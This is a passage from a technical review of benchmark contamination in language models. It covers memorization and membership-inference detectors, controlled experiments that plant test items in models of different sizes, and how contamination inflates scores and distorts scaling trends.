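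*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia through training and found that the model could reproduce many of the tokens in memorized passages well before it passed the strict 32-token test.

A forecaster who uses such a test to correct scores could introduce a new error. Suppose contamination has added 8 points to the scores of two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, but the test flags only the larger model. The uncorrected slope is right because both scores are inflated equally. Subtracting 8 points from only the larger model's score makes the slope too low by 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

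Tests that use greedy decoding, which gives the model one attempt, can also understate how quickly memorization grows with model size. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) compared greedy decoding with repeated random sampling. In one comparison, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of passages and sampling extracted up to 9.04%. The gap between the two methods was larger for larger models.

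Calibrating each model separately solves only part of the problem, because it equalizes only the false positives. For the book *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Cooper and colleagues needed a probability threshold of 10⁻²⁴ for the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters and 10⁻³⁶ for the one with 8 billion. Applying the larger model's threshold to both would miss every memorized passage to which the smaller model assigns a probability between these values. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may still have memorized a passage that fails the test, and separate thresholds don't guarantee that the test misses equally many such passages at every size.

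### Detectors for closed training data

For most commercial models, outsiders can't look up whether a benchmark was in the training data, so they have to infer it from how the model responds to the benchmark. This is a case of membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was used in training.

Min-K% is the average log-probability that a model gives to the least probable k percent of tokens (20%, for example) in a test item. The method assumes that an unseen text contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. In the baker question, any number of rolls could have been sold, so a model that gives "30" a high probability was probably trained on the item.

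Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned models on half of the questions in six benchmarks and tested whether detectors could tell the two halves apart. Although the models had seen the leaked questions recently, Min-K% and two similar scores rated a randomly chosen leaked question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one only about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 73%). Guessing would give 50%.

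Leaks in pretraining should be harder to find. Morris and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which membership inference becomes easier as models grow and harder as datasets grow. It predicts that most modern models have trained on too much text for membership inference to reliably detect an average passage. Under this law, leaks are harder to detect in the smaller of two models trained on the same data. Detection error rates at different sizes are easiest to measure in models such as the Hubble family, whose developers planted known text in the training data.

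The question-order test checks whether a model was trained on the benchmark's published file. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file with the questions in their published order and compares it with the probabilities for shuffled versions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to rank that order first than any other. With 99 shuffles, the published order would come first by chance only 1% of the time. This known false-positive rate is the test's great advantage, but it holds only if the order is arbitrary. If the file is sorted by topic or difficulty, even a clean model could assign the published order a higher probability. The test can also miss leaks, because questions that leaked one at a time, in a different order or in a paraphrase don't make the published order more probable. It also requires token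 probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Testers can also cut a question off partway and check whether the model supplies the rest, as Qwen2.5 does for many questions in MATH-500. This test assumes that the missing part can't be guessed from the beginning, which is a safer assumption when the missing part is longer. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters correctly continued 58% of unseen passages for one token, about 22% for three tokens and 1.84% for ten. These false-positive rates may not hold for benchmark questions, which often follow templates, so a tester should measure them on newly written questions in the same format. Testers usually don't know how often the test misses leaked questions, because that depends on how often each question appeared in the training data and how well the model memorized it.

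### Detection after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer. Their post-training often starts with worked solutions and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The worked solutions make contamination harder to detect, because an outsider may have the benchmark's questions and answers but not the solutions the model saw.

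Wang and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning affects evidence of contamination. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks when the worked solutions it was trained on included benchmark questions, and 38.4% when they did not. After further training with reinforcement learning on clean problems, the scores were 45.6% and 40.5%. About 5 of the original 9 points of inflation remained, but detectors generally became worse at separating leaked from clean questions. Forgetting alone does not explain this decline, because detection also got worse when reinforcement learning included the leaked questions again.

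Further experiments suggested that the training objective was hiding the contamination. Training the model on its own correct answers did not hide it, but adding importance sampling and clipping, two common components of reinforcement learning, did. Importance sampling reweights answers produced by an earlier version of the model, and clipping limits how much each answer can change the current model.

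The researchers also trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions as a last step. Scores rose sharply, but almost all the detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which removed most of the difference that the detectors rely on. These experiments used deliberate contamination, and the reinforcement-learning runs were short, at most 156 steps. Wang and colleagues expect longer training to hide even more contamination. If so, detectors could find less contamination in newer models simply because those models have had more reinforcement learning, and forecasters could not treat a falling detection rate as a sign that scores have become cleaner.

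Some scaling studies still rely on indirect checks of model outputs for memorization. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 7.7% of the problems. Contamination could produce this pattern if the small models had memorized those answers. Hakim argued against this explanation because 89% to 100% of the responses to a problem were unique, response lengths varied widely, and large models' wrong answers were more often long-winded than suspiciously short.

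None of this is strong evidence against contamination. Two models can both have memorized that the answer is 18 and still explain it in different words and at different lengths. The error analysis covers only problems that large models got wrong, while contamination mainly shows up in problems that a model gets right. Hakim concedes that the checks "reduce but cannot eliminate concerns". The study has better evidence for its own explanation, that large models make mistakes because they write too much. Asking them for brief answers raised their accuracy on the affected problems by 26 points, but this does not show whether the small models had seen the answers.

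### Why reciting a test item does not measure inflation

If a model can reproduce a long test item but not comparable new items, the test item was almost certainly in its training data. This does not prove that its score is inflated, because the model may have memorized the question without the answer or been able to solve the problem anyway.

Memorization can also inflate a model's score when the model can't recite the questions. Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark of 100 leaked questions. The first can write out 60 of them in full, answers included, but would have solved 57 of those anyway, so memorization adds only 3 points to its score. The second can't write out any, but it remembers the correct option for 15 questions it would otherwise have missed, so memorization adds 15 points. An extraction test would wrongly rank the first model's score as more inflated. A correction that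 marks recited items as wrong, like the Anti-Hack score, would take 60 points from the first model and none from the second.

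## Experiments that plant test items in models of different sizes

To measure score inflation directly, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one with test items planted in its training data, and subtract the clean model's score from the contaminated model's. Repeating the comparison at two or more sizes shows whether inflation grows with scale, and so whether contamination would change the slope of a trend across sizes or only raise every score by a similar amount.

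Training a separate model for every condition takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by planting a random part of a test set in a single model's training data and comparing the model's accuracy on the planted and unplanted items. Random selection should make the two groups equally hard. This comparison misses any benefit that the planted items bring to the unplanted ones, such as practice with the answer format.

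Experimenters also have to decide whether to hold total training tokens or tokens per parameter equal across model sizes, and studies have done both. If a small and a large model train on the same number of tokens, one copy of a test item makes up the same share of the training data for both, but the small model gets more tokens per parameter. If both train on 20 tokens per parameter, the large model trains on more tokens, so one copy makes up a smaller share of its data.

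### Memorizing an answer and using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022) showed in *Data Contamination* that a model can memorize a test answer without scoring much higher. They trained two sizes of BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test sentences. One of their datasets was SST-5, in which each sentence has one of five sentiment labels. They put 1,000 of its labelled test sentences in the training text and left out another 1,000.

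Magar and Schwartz defined memorization as the difference in how often the pretrained model filled in the right label for planted and unplanted sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on the training sentences, the usual way to use BERT, and measured exploitation, the difference in accuracy between planted and unplanted sentences after fine-tuning. Exploitation therefore measures how much leakage inflates accuracy on the leaked items.

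With 200 copies of the data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorization in the smaller model was still 15 points, but exploitation was less than 1 point. A forecaster who subtracted those 15 points from that model's score would overcorrect, because contamination had inflated the score by less than 1 point.

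BERT-large memorized more than BERT-base on all three datasets and at almost every corpus size. Exploitation did not simply increase with model size. In BERT-base it was 2 to 6 points with little Wikipedia text and shrank as the researchers added more. In BERT-large it appeared at 300 million tokens and grew to between 2 and 4 points. Exploitation also depended on the random seed used in fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about current models, which train on thousands of times more text and usually answer without fine-tuning on the task.

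### Larger models gain more from the same copies

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a much larger experiment on translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens and planted test sentences from WMT 2023, a public translation benchmark. Before planting anything, they removed the roughly 10% of test examples that they found already in the training data. Each contaminated run started from a checkpoint of the clean model, which cut the compute by more than half and gave both versions the same early training.

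The main measure was BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on up to four. The factor b lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference, and is otherwise 1. Suppose the reference is "The baker filled four large trays with rolls" and the model writes "big" instead of "large". The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is 50. (In practice, researchers pool the counts over the whole test set.) One synonym can therefore halve the score of a good translation, while a model that has memorized the reference gets 100.

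The table shows English-to-German scores when the researchers planted each sentence together with its translation, 90% of the way through training.

| Copies of each test pair | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.71 | 30.95 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 23.37 | 34.34 | 10.97 |
| 10 | 25.60 | 40.64 | 15.04 |
| 100 | 28.70 | 47.55 | 18.85 |

With 10 copies, the smaller model gained 3.89 BLEU points and the larger one gained 9.69, about 2.5 times as much. Kocyigit and colleagues report the same average ratio over all conditions with complete pairs. The larger model used eight times the compute, and contamination raises the slope between the two models from 10.2 to 16.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who extended each line by another factor of eight in compute would predict a score of about 40 from the clean results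 and about 56 from the contaminated ones.

The English to German result is typical. With 10 late copies, the larger model gained more BLEU points than the smaller one in all 13 language pairs that the researchers tabulated, even though its higher clean scores left it less room for improvement in every pair.

Some of the gain could be real improvement, because correct translations are good training data. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this on the WMT 2024 test, which they had not planted. The same 10 copies of the planted test raised the English-to-German score on WMT 2024 by 1.25 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.86 at 8 billion. Most of the gain on the planted test therefore came from having seen its sentences, although they warn that BLEU differences at different score levels are not strictly comparable.

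However, the effect of size depends on the measure. The researchers also graded the translations with MetricX, a neural model trained to judge translation quality, which gives better translations lower scores. In the English-to-German case with 10 copies, the smaller model improved by 1.45 and the larger by 1.26. The gap between them shrank from 2.19 to 2.00, so contamination made the MetricX trend slightly flatter, although it had made the BLEU trend much steeper. Averaged over the 13 language pairs, the larger model gained 2.4 times as much as the smaller one in BLEU but only 1.3 times as much in MetricX. Kocyigit and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the limited range of MetricX. Another possible explanation is that BLEU rewards exact wording, if the larger model more often reproduced the reference word for word. Under either explanation, the factor of 2.5 is specific to BLEU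 and should not be applied to other benchmarks.

Planted copies of test items had no measurable effect on scores in languages the models knew almost nothing of. Kocyigit and colleagues planted test pairs in Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, languages they had otherwise deliberately left out of the training data. Even 100 copies raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Wolof-to-English score only from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU. A model may need some skill before a few copies of the answers help it. If so, contamination could begin to raise scores at about the size where real ability appears, making that ability seem to emerge more suddenly than it does.

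*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found a size effect in the same direction on English benchmarks. The Hubble family includes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted text. The researchers randomly assigned each test item to appear between 0 and 256 times, so the items that appeared zero times serve as a comparison group within each contaminated model. The planted text, which also included book passages and invented biographies, made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. At 500 billion tokens, the larger model showed more memorization than the smaller one on all tasks at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

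In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single planted copy raised accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag, and PIQA (physical common sense). Planting so many kinds of text in one model could have mixed up their effects, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues also trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one category of planted text, and got matching results.

They also tested methods for detecting leaked questions on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, where they knew which MMLU questions it had seen and how often. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, was the best of four methods on questions with few copies. Its AUROC was 58% for questions planted once, 73% for four copies and 94% for sixteen, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outsider would struggle to identify leaks at the number of copies that raised accuracy in the models trained on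 less text. The detection and accuracy results come from different benchmarks and training lengths, so together they only suggest that undetectable leaks can inflate scores.

Both experiments trained the small and large models on the same number of tokens, which left the small model far more overtrained. In Hubble, 500 billion tokens is about 22 times the compute-optimal number for the small model and 3.7 times for the large one. A forecaster can't assume that inflation differs by the same amount in a family whose larger models also train on more text. Two sizes also can't show whether inflation rises steadily with scale, and Kocyigit and colleagues say the trend might not hold above 8 billion parameters.

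### A jump in accuracy near 100 replicas

Schaeffer and colleagues instead trained models of five sizes (34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters) from scratch, all on 20 tokens per parameter. They planted the whole MATH test set in the training data between 0 and 3,162 times. The copies replaced web text, so the total number of tokens stayed the same. The highest settings were impossible for the smallest models, because 1,000 copies of the test set contain more tokens than those models' entire training data.

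Accuracy rose from near the baseline at 10 replicas towards the ceiling at around 100. A hundred replicas made up about 21% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's, both very large shares for an accidental leak. Larger models gained more at every number of replicas, even though each replica was a smaller share of their training data. This supports the size effect, because the smaller share should have reduced their gains.

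The models had essentially no mathematical skill. The best uncontaminated score in the paper's comparison of rewritten problems is 0.04%, or 2 of 5,000 problems. The models' scores therefore measure only recall, which makes the effect of memory easy to see. But the results don't cover the case forecasters care about most, where a model can solve part of the benchmark and remembers another part.

While running these tests, Schaeffer and colleagues also found an error in a widely used evaluation program. It scored the benchmark's reference solutions at only about 70% because it failed to read many correct answers. They reported the error, and a fix followed in August 2025. A forecaster who combines MATH scores from before and after the fix could mistake the change in grading for progress.

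### The claim that one replica is worth infinite compute

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how much additional compute an uncontaminated model would need to match a contaminated one. For each number of replicas R, they fitted the cross-entropy loss on the test set as a function of pretraining compute C:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

E is the value that the loss approaches with unlimited compute, C₀ is the multiplier and α is the exponent. The fitted E falls from 3.594 without contamination to 0.0347 with 316 replicas. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 2.7% and 96.6% for the correct next token.

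Almost all the contaminated models, including those with a single replica, had a loss below 3.594, the level at which the fitted curve for uncontaminated models flattens out. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that contamination can lower loss more than an "infinite" amount of compute would, assuming the fitted curve holds at any amount of compute.

There are far too few data to support that conclusion. The uncontaminated curve has three parameters fitted to only five models. The largest used roughly 100 times the compute of the smallest, and the floor is an extrapolation from that range to infinite compute. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and replica count, so the variation in loss between repeated runs is unknown. The curve fit the measured losses closely, but it may not hold outside their range. It is also hard to believe that even a huge model trained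 on clean web text could never give the next token of a MATH solution more than a 2.7% probability on average, as a floor of 3.594 would imply.

One replica may also have lowered the loss without the model memorizing particular answers. The MATH test set consists of competition mathematics in a fixed layout, and a model trained on general web text has seen little like it, so planting the test set also teaches the model notation and style. Fine-tuning on the separate MATH training set also lowered the test loss of models with few or no replicas. A better comparison for the single replica would be a model trained on an equal amount of similar problems from outside the test set.

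The claim is also about loss rather than accuracy. With 1 to 10 replicas, the models had lower loss on the solutions but still solved almost none of the problems. Magar and Schwartz similarly found that memorizing labels did not always raise the final score. A forecast based on loss could therefore be badly wrong at a level of contamination that does not visibly change accuracy.

### Reworded items and changed formats

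To find out what the contaminated models had learned, Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on two altered versions of the test problems, one with new wording but the same numbers, and one with the same wording but new numbers and answers. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% on both versions, at every model size and contamination level tested. The models had memorized particular texts and had learned no mathematics they could apply to a close variant.

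Exact wording mattered less in Singh's *LeakScale* experiment. Each task asks for the value that belongs to a key. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, exposure still added 3.21 to 10.31 points, almost the same as before. When he renamed the fields and other parts of the interface, it added 2.80 to 5.60 points. The key stayed the same, so the models only had to recognize it and choose one of four values. A MATH solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so a model that recites it has more chances to make a mistake when the opening changes.

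Short answers don't guarantee that a model can recall what it memorized when the wording changes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the models failed to answer the original questions. Models trained on paraphrased biographies, however, could give the personal details in response to new prompts. Reworded contamination may therefore inflate scores on some benchmarks but not others, and the experiments don't yet show how to predict which.

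Contamination can also lower a score. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words fits a blank, as in "The lamp did not fit in the box because the ___ was too large." Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted some items as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they planted an item as a multiple-choice question but tested it as a sentence with a blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A forecaster who subtracted an estimate of inflation based on the number of copies would move the score further from its uncontaminated value.

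The models also did worse on near-twins of planted WinoGrande items than on entirely new items. A near-twin changes a word or two so that the other answer becomes correct, for example "too small" instead of "too large". A model that had memorized the original answer would get the twin wrong. Training on the planted items also added little to general skill. On items they had not seen in any form, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones on most benchmarks, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag.

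Planting only part of a test item usually has a much smaller effect than planting all of it. When Kocyigit and colleagues planted only the source sentences or only the translations, BLEU sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In the English-to-German case with 10 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.62 points from the English sentences alone, 2.14 from the German sentences alone and 9.69 from complete pairs. Planting more copies of one side did not generally raise BLEU.

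The researchers also planted both sides of each pair as separate texts, as might happen on the web when questions and answers are in different files. This inflated scores less than complete pairs did but more than the translations alone, and the additional inflation was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. A search that looks only for complete items would miss this kind of contamination.

### Timing, further training and sampling

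Two models trained on the same test items, repeated equally often, can still differ in score inflation if the items appeared at different points in training. In the 8-billion-parameter translation model, planting 100 copies at one point in training raised the German-to-English score sharply, but much of the gain faded afterwards. Early copies caused the highest peak but left less inflation at the end than late ones. Copies spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the way through training left the most inflation. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter Hubble models no longer retained text planted in the first quarter, and they retained text from the last quarter better than text spread over the whole run.

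The effect of early leaks faded in both experiments, but the results differed on whether late or evenly spread leaks have more effect. Magar and Schwartz had found the opposite for early leaks, with exploitation of up to 17 points when the copies came first and none when they came last. Their learning rate fell during training, so each late example changed the model less, and exploitation of late copies rose when the rate was held constant. The newer experiments deserve more weight because they are closer to how developers train models today. They also suggest that studies which add test items to a nearly finished model overstate the effect of a leak early in pretraining.

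Further training on new text can dilute contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. This lowered the test loss of models with few replicas, as more training normally does, but raised it in models with many. The number of replicas at which the effect reversed fell from 32 at 34 million parameters to 1 at 93 million. Larger models therefore lost their advantage from contamination more easily when overtrained, although they gained more from it at 20 tokens per parameter. This change was measured over less than a threefold range of sizes, so it can't be extended to modern models. Bordt and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the effect of contamination weakened similarly on multiple-choice benchmarks, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

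Fine-tuning on the MATH training set lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 replicas, made no difference at 10 and raised the loss of models with more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were apparently learning something useful while forgetting the test solutions, and at these sizes the forgetting had the larger effect on the test loss. If the same happens in larger models, a chart that mixes base and fine-tuned models could show an apparent decline in ability that comes from forgetting the test solutions.

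The sampling temperature a tester uses can also change inflation after training. At temperature 0 the model always outputs its most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it outputs less probable tokens more often. Accuracy on MATH was stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, it fell by a factor of up to 40 in highly contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 in models with 10 replicas or fewer.

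Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that sampling at high temperature acts as a "truth serum" that removes the benefit of contamination. They showed that it disrupts memorized solutions in small models, but none of those models had much real skill at solving the problems. Testers who want to use temperature to correct scores would first need evidence that it lowers scores much less for models that can actually solve the problems.

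Longer solutions are more fragile because a single wrong token can take the model off the memorized text. At 316 replicas, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the average loss at the t-th token of a solution, written here with new letters:

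loss at token t = u + a · t^(−b)

The first term stays constant and the second shrinks as the model gets further into the text. Adding the losses over all tokens gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the model recites the whole solution. If u is 0.01 and the second term is negligible, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. If u is zero, the probability still falls towards zero when b is 1 or less, but more slowly. When u is zero and b is above 1, the losses shrink so quickly that their sum stays bounded. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the probability levels off at about 27% as the solution gets longer.

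Contamination should therefore inflate scores on short answers at exposure levels that have no visible effect on long ones. Consistent with this, the Hubble models gained accuracy on some benchmarks after a single copy, while the models tested on MATH needed about 100 copies. But the Hubble models were also much larger and trained on different data, so answer length may explain only part of the difference.

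### A larger model that sometimes gained less

In Singh's experiment, the larger model, Gemma 4 31B, did not always gain more than the smaller one, Mistral 7B. Singh used adapters on both models. The tasks were in Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. The last column gives the gain after he renamed the fields.

| Tasks | Model | Temperature | Adapter scale | Gain on exact tasks (points) | Gain after renaming (points) |
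|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 0.3125 | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| SQL | Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 | 0.4375 | 10.66 | 5.60 |
| Python | Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 0.40625 | 7.20 | 2.80 |
| Python | Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 0.28125 | 4.26 | 4.51 |

Without exposure, both models had an accuracy of about 25% in both languages, so they had about the same room for improvement. On the exact tasks, the gains correspond to recall rates of about 4% for Mistral and 14% for Gemma on SQL, and about 10% for Mistral and 6% for Gemma on Python. Gemma's recall rate was thus more than three times Mistral's on SQL but lower on Python.

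This experiment does not isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and Singh set the temperature and adapter scale separately for each combination of model and language. The adapter scale controls how strongly the added weights affect the model, and in each language the model with the higher scale gained more on the exact tasks. The settings could therefore explain the reversal between SQL and Python, but they can't explain everything, because Gemma gained more in both languages after the renaming, with the same settings. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each combination, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs. The exposure also came after pretraining, so the result may not apply to items that leak into a web corpus.

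## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Many developers now train models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times that amount, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. A few copies of a test question make up a tiny share of so much text, so their effect on the score may disappear before training ends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested when this happens by varying model size, the number of training tokens and the number of copies.

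### Several levels of contamination in one training run

Bordt and colleagues trained models with between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens of educational web text. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy (school science), Social IQa (social situations) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others, with their correct answers, at random positions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each. For each number of repetitions, inflation is the model's accuracy on the inserted questions minus its accuracy on the 10,000 held-out ones.

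Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for every number of copies, and they say this shared run needs less compute but is messier. Its main risk is that a planted question helps the model answer a held-out one, because benchmarks contain many near-duplicates. For example, two PIQA questions ask how to close a cabinet and have almost the same answer. Bordt and colleagues therefore filtered the questions, dropping 29,756 of the 33,410 in Social IQa. After the filtering, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on held-out questions and a clean model scored 41.9%, so the planted questions gave little or no help with the held-out ones.

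### Model size against training tokens

With the training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of the benchmark data inflated the score by 5 points at 124 million parameters and by 20 points at 1.6 billion. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, twelve copies inflated the score by 14.7 points at the compute-optimal number of tokens, by 18 points at twice that number, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero at 15 times that number. Bordt and colleagues describe the decline as monotone, but the increase from 14.7 to 18 points suggests that inflation may rise a little before it falls.

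In a compute-optimal series, parameters and tokens grow together, and their effects oppose each other. The table shows score inflation in points for four compute-optimal models, with the recall rate in parentheses.

| Parameters | Clean score | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 (0.10) | 14.7 (0.25) | 38.5 (0.67) | 54.2 (0.94) |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 (0.20) | 25.2 (0.46) | 44.5 (0.80) | 50.8 (0.92) |
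| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 (0.31) | 32.1 (0.63) | 43.8 (0.86) | 46.9 (0.92) |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 (0.32) | 30.3 (0.63) | 39.8 (0.83) | 43.3 (0.90) |

Bordt and colleagues published the accuracies but not the recall rates, which are a separate calculation from the inflation formula. Every question in a planted group leaked, so the recall rate is the inflation divided by the room left above the clean score. For the smallest model with four copies, that is 5.9/57.8, or about 0.10. (The paper labels the third level 32 copies in its table and 36 in its description of the method.)

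Whether larger models gain more from contamination depends on the number of copies. Larger models have less room to improve, because they would miss fewer answers without contamination. With four copies, they still gain more, because the share of otherwise-missed answers that a model recalls triples from the smallest model to the largest. With 144 copies, every model recalls about nine in ten of the answers it would otherwise have missed, so the larger models gain less.

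Leakage has a large effect on the trend. Between the smallest and the largest model, the clean score rises by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the whole benchmark had leaked four times, the rise would be 8.8 points. If the benchmark had leaked 144 times, the score would fall slightly as the models grew.

Each row comes from a single training run, and differences of one or two points are within the margin of error. The results for 4 and 12 copies suggest that the recall rate stops rising after 774 million parameters, but the evidence is too weak to confirm this. The table also has no results for a single copy. Bordt and colleagues extrapolate from the 774-million-parameter model that one copy could add as much as 3 points. In preliminary runs they often saw differences of one or two points, which were too small to measure reliably with their question groups.

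### Capacity and dose

Test items can thus inflate one model's score greatly and another's hardly at all. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive to memorize (how much memorizing the test set would reduce the training loss). In this account, benchmark performance depends on the dose of test data, and model size determines how much effect a given dose has.

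The share of test items in the training data matters because training minimizes the average loss over all tokens, and memorizing a smaller share of them lowers that average less. Suppose that test items make up 0.1% of the training tokens and that memorizing them would lower their loss by 2 per token. The average loss would fall by 0.002. With ten times as much training text and the same number of copies of the test items, it would fall by only 0.0002.

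Results from the Hubble models support this account's claim about dose. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the texts made up 0.08% of the smaller set and 0.016% of the larger one. In the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies when the training set was larger. This held for nearly all tasks, including those based on book passages and biographies as well as test questions.

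Among the compute-optimal models, the largest has a much higher recall rate than the smallest at a similar dose. The smallest model's training data had 12 copies in 2.5 billion tokens, and the largest model's had 144 copies in 32 billion, which is between four and five copies per billion tokens in both cases. The recall rate was 0.25 for the smallest model and 0.90 for the largest. A forecaster who knew the dose but ignored model size would badly misjudge the inflation of at least one of these models.

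### How a model forgets leaked questions

To isolate the effect of later text, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the compute-optimal amount of 2.5 billion tokens. They inserted the test questions only in the second 2.5 billion tokens. The model's loss on these questions dropped well below its loss on held-out ones, and the gap then narrowed as training continued. After another 2.5 billion tokens, accuracy was still inflated regardless of how many times a question had been inserted. After 12.5 billion more, no difference in accuracy remained, even for questions inserted 144 times.

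This forgetting required new text. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the gap in loss settled above zero. The spacing of the copies also mattered. In the runs with planted questions throughout, inflation was greatest for questions whose copies were spread most evenly, ahead of those whose copies came mostly near the end. The translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues had the same result, but the Hubble models retained late insertions best. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so copies on different web pages tend to be spread out. Experiments that insert all copies in one short period may therefore overstate how much a model forgets in ordinary training.

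Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay. AdamW, a common training algorithm, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step before it adds the new update. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the weight decay, an update made at step s keeps this fraction of its original size at the final step T:

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) · (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) · … · (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what remains of every earlier update, so about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps.

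An update's influence can outlast its direct contribution because it also changed the model from which all later updates started. A small w therefore does not prove that the model has forgotten the text behind the update. Bordt and colleagues tested the connection between w and forgetting by continuing to train the contaminated model with four values of λ. Higher values made forgetting faster, and in all four cases the effect of 144 copies faded faster than w. Weight decay is not the only cause of forgetting, since the model still forgot much of the leak without it, though more slowly. Without weight decay, some inflation from 144 copies remained after the five additional compute-optimal amounts of data.

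### From OLMo-7B to Llama 3

Bordt and colleagues also measured forgetting in a larger model. They started from a mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-7B, inserted every question from four benchmarks into the training data four times, and then continued training on the model's normal text. The leak raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain was gone. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, while scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were still inflated by about 2 points.

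A 1-billion-parameter version lost 96% of a 15-point gain in a much shorter time. The two forgetting curves matched closely when the researchers stretched the smaller model's curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the parameter counts. This suggests a model with 5.9 times the parameters needs 5.9 times as much new text to forget the same leak. Two models are too few to establish that rule, but the rule would explain why the number of tokens per parameter matters more than the total number of tokens.

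The conclusion about Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, is an extrapolation. Bordt and colleagues calculated w from the learning-rate schedule and an assumed weight decay of 0.1, and inferred that the model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The same calculation gives a figure of 40% for the full training run of OLMo-7B. Bordt and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and say that results above 7 billion parameters would need further experiments.

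Even if the inference is right, it gives little reason to trust the larger model's scores. If a question has four copies at random positions in the training data, the chance that all four fall in the first tenth is 1 in 10,000. The larger model may have forgotten more than this calculation suggests, since the small model forgot faster than w, but these experiments do not show how much more.

### A second experiment with some inflation left

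In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the newer OLMo 2 family. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the compute-optimal number. The same training run included nine other experiments on subjects such as data poisoning and mathematical reasoning.

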